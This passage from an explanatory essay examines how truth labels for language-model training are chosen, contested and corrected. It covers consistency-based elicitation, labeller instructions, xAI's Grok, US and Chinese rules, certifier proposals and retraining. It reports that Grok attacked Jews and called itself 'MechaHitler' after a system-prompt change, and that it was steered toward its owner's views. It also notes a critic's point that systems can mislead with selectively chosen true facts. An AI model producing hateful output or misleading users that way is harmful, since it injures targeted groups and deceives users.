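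### A coherent set of labels can be false

Consistency can't rule out the liberal answers, which are easy to predict from one another and contain no contradictions. Conservative answers would have met the same conditions. Wen and colleagues built a simpler case, in which the "better" poem of each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because that rule had no connection to the model's idea of a good poem. The two cases show that ICM finds whichever rule comes most naturally to the model for the task, and the developer has no guarantee that this rule is truth.

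Medicine before the nineteenth century was coherent too. Physicians believed that fevers came from an excess of blood, that leeches drew off the excess, and that patients therefore cooled down. Suppose a model trained only on their books has to label those three statements and a fourth, "leeches cure fevers". If all four are marked "true", the model might give each label a probability of 95% in light of the others, so *M* = 4 × log 0.95, or about −0.2. If the fourth is marked "false" instead, the model might give that label a probability of 5% and each of the others 90%, so *M* is about −3.3. Neither labelling contains a contradiction that a simple rule would catch, so ICM would choose the one with the higher *M*, which wrongly marks "leeches cure fevers" as "true".

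A modern model is better able to reject most popular myths because it has read the debunkings too, and labelling "antibiotics cure colds" as true conflicts with much of what it has read about viruses. ICM's high score on TruthfulQA, which is full of misconceptions, suggests that consistency can favour the truth over a myth, although the possible leak makes it hard to know how strongly. Shrivastava and colleagues still see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to work where a false human belief is both consistent and prominent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgements, where nobody can check the labels against an outcome and a coherent set of them could easily be one culture's opinions.

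A developer could try taking some labels from outside sources, such as clinical trials or forecasts whose outcomes are known, and using consistency to extend them to everything else. Canavan and colleagues tested a basic version, which trained a probe on the CCS loss together with correct labels for the easy size comparisons. They also tried combining many different probes, in the hope that at least one tracked the truth. Both ideas sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably on all three challenges. Labels about which number is larger may be too unlike the subjects in dispute. Canavan and colleagues also warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because a developer who needs such a method has no correct labels that would reveal them.

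## Who chooses the labellers, and how are their labels corrected?

Developers who take labels from clinical trials or forecasts still have to decide which trials to trust and which questions to ask. The political half of the standard objection is about who has the right to make these decisions. A lawyer who would judge every case correctly still isn't entitled to pass sentence. Similarly, a company whose labellers were right 99% of the time wouldn't have the right to settle every question for everyone else.

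It is also practical to have more than one labeller, because even an expert body can be wrong. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. A labeller would have been sensible to trust it, since few bodies know more about infectious disease. But scientists who study airborne particles disagreed and published their evidence, and in December 2021 the WHO described the virus as airborne. The WHO met Mill's condition that an opinion stay open to refutation, because outsiders were free to dispute its claim.

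A company that labels only its own training data is far from being the sole authority on truth, as long as people can turn to other sources. A government that made every developer use the same labels would come much closer.

### Labellers follow instructions

Most labellers don't decide what their labels mean. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and on 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers. In Buenos Aires, labellers took their doubts to a reviewer, who passed the hard ones to a team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. One reviewer had been certain of her interpretation on an earlier project, but when the client rejected it, she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

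Miceli and colleagues describe a client who wanted the vehicles at a petrol station counted but gave no categories, so the labelling team tried to guess which categories the client would value. In Sofia, labellers sorted photographs of faces into seven ethnic groups from a list the client had emailed, and found the task easy. Managers at several companies more or less defined quality as doing what the client expects. The researchers found that nobody recorded who had made these decisions or why.

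A client can reasonably decide whether an ambulance counts as a van, because the client knows what the product is for. Whether antibiotics cure colds doesn't depend on the client's decision, but labellers could easily receive instructions about truth through the same chain of command. If an instruction were mistaken, every labeller who followed it would make the same error, so pooling their labels wouldn't correct it.

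Labellers are also in a weak position to object. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had not been paid for it. On some platforms, clients can keep labels they have refused to pay for, and can block workers who offer feedback. This gives workers a strong incentive to follow instructions they think are wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, includes some of the instructions OpenAI gave its labellers. They define a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail in 2016, for example, the answer should reject the premise. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told labellers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. They could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only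 slightly less truthful, unless the subject was something like medical or legal advice. But while collecting the training data, OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness first. The same labeller could therefore rank the same two answers differently at different stages, without changing her mind about which was true.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the training text

In June 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user that more American political violence since 2016 had come from the right than from the left. Gold's *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* reports that Musk called this "objectively false", although Grok had cited government sources such as the Department of Homeland Security. Within three days he announced a plan, quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), to have a new version of Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of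 human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then train on the result. He also asked users of X for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and their suggestions included Holocaust denial.

Rewriting false text goes much further than Trott's scheme, which keeps the text and marks it. The model never trains on the rejected version, and outsiders can't find the changes unless the company publishes both versions. A model trained on Grok's corrections would also learn Grok's mistakes.

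xAI then made its first changes through the *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before each conversation. On 7 July, it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The next day, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Fortune (2025), xAI removed most of the more offensive posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

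Grok 4 came out the same week. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that, when asked whether people should colonise Mars, it began by looking up Musk's latest posts on the subject. On another occasion, Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, which is his own view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The question has no factual answer, so the change can't have corrected an error.

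But his control was incomplete. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. The test measured political direction rather than accuracy, so some of the changes in either direction could have made the answers more accurate.

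The closest public counterpart to the rewritten corpus is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk launched in October 2025 with more than 885,000 articles written by Grok. According to Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, Musk said Grok had worked through a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, changing them and adding material from elsewhere on the internet. Readers can only suggest corrections, and the guidelines for reviewing suggestions aren't public. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, nevertheless credits it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Wikipedia also makes plenty of mistakes, but it publishes its rules and every article's history, so readers can see who changed what.

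Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that a few companies control these models and that their incentives may differ from their users'. She suggested treating powerful models more like public utilities. Regulators usually oversee utilities, though, so this would shift some of the decisions from companies to governments.

### Truthfulness as a condition of American contracts

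The American government has set conditions as a customer. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
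- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them.

A good set of soft labels would largely satisfy the first principle. The second is more awkward because the order requires neutrality but names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government decided one political dispute in advance.

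The agency that buys a model judges whether it complies. In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them to put the principles into their contracts and to collect documents from suppliers about the model and its acceptable uses. Suppliers must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a supplier that doesn't correct a breach within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

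Neither document lists true statements or sets a test of truthfulness that every model must pass. This avoids an official answer key, but two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Companies can still sell other models to customers outside government, but a developer may prefer to train a single model that satisfies its largest customers, which would extend the government's influence beyond its own offices.

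### China's rules on training data and labelling

China regulates the training data itself. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Three of the articles are particularly relevant:

- **Article 4** requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids several kinds of content, including content that endangers national security and false, harmful information.
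- **Article 7** requires providers to take effective measures to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data.
- **Article 8** requires clear, specific and workable rules for labelling by people. Providers must also train their labellers, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy.

The April 2023 draft would have required providers to guarantee that their data were true and accurate. The final version requires only effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy, a standard that fallible labellers can meet. Most of Article 8 would be good practice anywhere.

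Providers write the labelling rules, but the Cyberspace Administration of China and other government departments judge whether those rules meet the requirements of the measures as a whole. During an inspection, a provider must explain its data sources, labelling rules and algorithms. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, reviewers should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% should be free of listed security risks. The first category on that list is content that violates core socialist values.

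The two demands can conflict. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would make the training data more truthful, but a Chinese provider could hardly include it. Users can complain about the service, but they can't expect the provider to correct a label that the state wants to keep, whatever the evidence. The political objection is strongest in such cases, and better labellers wouldn't resolve it.

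### Several bodies instead of one

*Truthful AI* compares a central body that decides what AI systems may say to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. It proposes that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Institutions called *certifiers* would apply this standard to systems before release, and others called *adjudicators* would use it to rule on challenged statements. Other organisations could try to make released systems say false things and publish the results, as consumer groups do when they test products.

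The report suggests that adjudicators should rely on evidence rather than on their own earlier rulings. Otherwise, a politically chosen judge could make a bad ruling that later judges, or AI systems approved under it, would repeat for years. The report also suggests that an AI system should be free to disagree openly, by saying that the adjudicator would probably consider its next statement false and then making its case. In the report's example, this would have helped a health agency that wanted its AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne.

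It also tentatively recommends several evaluation bodies instead of one, while warning that this raises the chance that some group captures at least one of them. Suppose there are five bodies and each has an independent 20% chance of capture. There is then a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one is captured, but only about a 6% chance that a majority are. If developers can choose their certifier, a dishonest developer will pick the captured body. If they need approval from all five, the captured body can block an honest developer. A majority rule avoids both problems unless most of the bodies are captured, which is more likely if the same government appoints all five.

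A commenter in an online discussion argued that biased groups have already captured almost all such bodies, to varying degrees. If each body instead has an 80% chance of capture, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five remains independent, compared with 20% for a single body. On this view, the best reason to have several bodies is that one might be honest. *Truthful AI* also suggests decentralised evaluation, modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, which would be harder to capture because it has many participants who are hard to identify. Community Notes has some of the same strengths, but it leaves many false claims unlabelled.

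The most thorough critic objected to the word "truthful" because an adjudicator can only measure whether a statement seems true to the adjudicator, which the critic called *credibility*. A system trained to pass the adjudicator's test could become an evaluation simulator that reproduces the judgments of an official institution instead of a labeller's.

The critic also described "cherished illusions", falsehoods that nearly everybody wants to believe. If 95% of the public couldn't bear to hear that a belief was false, companies and standards bodies would be unlikely to insist that it was. Decentralised bodies would face the same pressure. A system that had to remain consistent would then need more falsehoods to support the first.

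A third criticism was that a ban on explicit falsehoods leaves other ways to mislead. A system can choose its facts selectively, tell a suggestive story, or say something true that will predictably lead a user to a wrong conclusion. These methods could work better if certification made people trust the system more. The critic wanted users to experience a standard's failures in harmless settings, so they would learn what a certificate doesn't cover.

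These are good arguments against treating a certificate as proof of truth, but weaker ones against having any standard. In another discussion of the report, a supporter replied that critics tend to pick a few famous errors when they should compare an institution's whole record with the alternatives. Many of people's questions aren't controversial, and a standard could reduce errors on those even if it didn't correct cherished illusions. On capture, the critic argued that the powerful get control over AI speech by default, and that nobody has designed an institution that reliably resists this. The cases of Grok and China partly support this argument.

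### How to keep labels correctable

An institution that can't avoid mistakes can at least make them easy to find and reverse. Miceli and colleagues recommend recording whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning produced the categories, and who resolved disagreements. For truth labels, a developer also needs to store the evidence. The record of one label might look like this:

| | Original label | Corrected label |
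|---|---|---|
| Claim | COVID-19 is airborne | COVID-19 is airborne |
| Label | False | True |
| Evidence | WHO post, 28 March 2020 | Studies of outbreaks; WHO advice, December 2021 |
| Labeller and reviewer | No. 212, no. 31 | No. 87, no. 140 |
| Instruction followed | "Use WHO advice" | "Use WHO advice and published studies" |
| Dataset version | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Each entry helps the developer find other errors. Once the developer knows that the post was wrong, they can search for every other label that relied on it. If labeller 212 often makes mistakes, somebody can recheck the rest of her work. If the instruction was wrong, rechecking one labeller would miss most of the errors. The developer should also keep version 1.0, so that outsiders can see what changed and researchers can repeat old experiments. The public version should identify labellers by code number rather than name, especially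 if they label claims about a government that might punish them.

Outsiders need a way to appeal against labels, and someone other than the original labeller should decide each appeal and publish the reasons. The decision should depend on the evidence, not the number of appeals, so that an organised campaign can't relabel whatever it dislikes. Outsiders can also correct measurements. The acknowledgements in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the researchers behind TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the benchmark's automatic scoring had exaggerated OpenAI's gains.

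Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody notices and cares about, so the developer should also recheck random samples. If auditors check 500 labels and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%. A rate just below 0.6% would still mean almost 6,000 errors in a million labels, and the estimate assumes that the auditors don't make the same mistakes as the labellers.

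In ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health, laboratories submit judgements on whether a genetic variant causes disease, from "benign" to "pathogenic", with "uncertain significance" in the middle. Researchers use these labels to train and test programs that predict which variants are harmful. Each submission names the laboratory and has a version number that goes up when the laboratory revises it. If laboratories disagree, ClinVar shows the conflict. Panels of experts can add a review that ranks above the individual submissions, which stay visible.

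In 2017, Steven Harrison and colleagues reported that four laboratories had re-examined 242 genetic variants on which they disagreed. The laboratories applied current criteria and shared their internal data, which resolved 211 of the disagreements (87%) without a final authority. Most of the remaining disagreements persisted because the laboratories weighed the same evidence differently. Agreement doesn't prove that the new labels were right, but the laboratories reached it by comparing evidence instead of voting.

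Geneticists have also used outside evidence to correct a shared error. In 2016, Arjun Manrai and colleagues showed that laboratories had wrongly labelled several genetic variants as causes of an inherited heart disease. The variants were fairly common among healthy Black Americans, but earlier studies had compared patients with groups that included few or no Black people. Larger and more diverse genetic surveys exposed the mistake, and laboratories relabelled the variants as benign. The new labels did not correct the reports some patients had already received, which said that they carried a dangerous variant.

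### Why a corrected dataset doesn't correct the model

A deployed model is in the same position as those old reports. Training uses the labels to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the finished model doesn't consult the dataset again. The developer can't simply subtract a wrong label's effect either. Suppose that training starts with the numbers *w*₀ and takes two steps of size η:

*w*₁ = *w*₀ − η*g*₁(*w*₀)

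*w*₂ = *w*₁ − η*g*₂(*w*₁).

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients, which show how the loss on each example changes as the numbers change. If the first label was wrong, adding η*g*₁(*w*₀) back to *w*₂ would not fully undo the error, because the second step was calculated at *w*₁, which the wrong label had already affected. After millions of steps, the only exact remedy is to return to a point before the wrong label and train again from there.

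In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a way to correct labels with less retraining. A developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Correcting a single label then means retraining only one of the 20 models. This works well for isolated mistakes, but it helps much less when many labels share an error. If 100 labels repeat the antibiotics myth and are distributed at random, there is about an 89% chance that every part contains at least one, in which case all 20 models need retraining. Training 20 large language models instead of one would also leave each with much less data.

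Developers usually prefer repairs that take fewer resources. They can fine-tune the model on corrected examples, but Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents to change what a model accepted about a single claim. They can also put the correction in the system prompt or let the model look it up. xAI's experience with Grok shows how quickly a new prompt can change a model's answers, and how easily one company can make such a change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If developers published each version of the prompt with its date, outsiders could at least notice these changes.

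A wrong label can also keep affecting other models after it is corrected. A classifier trained on version 1.0 of the dataset may have filtered the training text for a later model, and a smaller model may have learned from a larger model's answers. Developers therefore need to record which dataset version each model learned from, directly or through another model, so they know what to retrain or retest after a correction.

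The retest should cover the claim's consequences as well as its wording. A model fine-tuned on the corrected COVID-19 label might produce the statement that the virus is airborne but still produce advice that keeping two metres apart makes a crowded, unventilated room safe.
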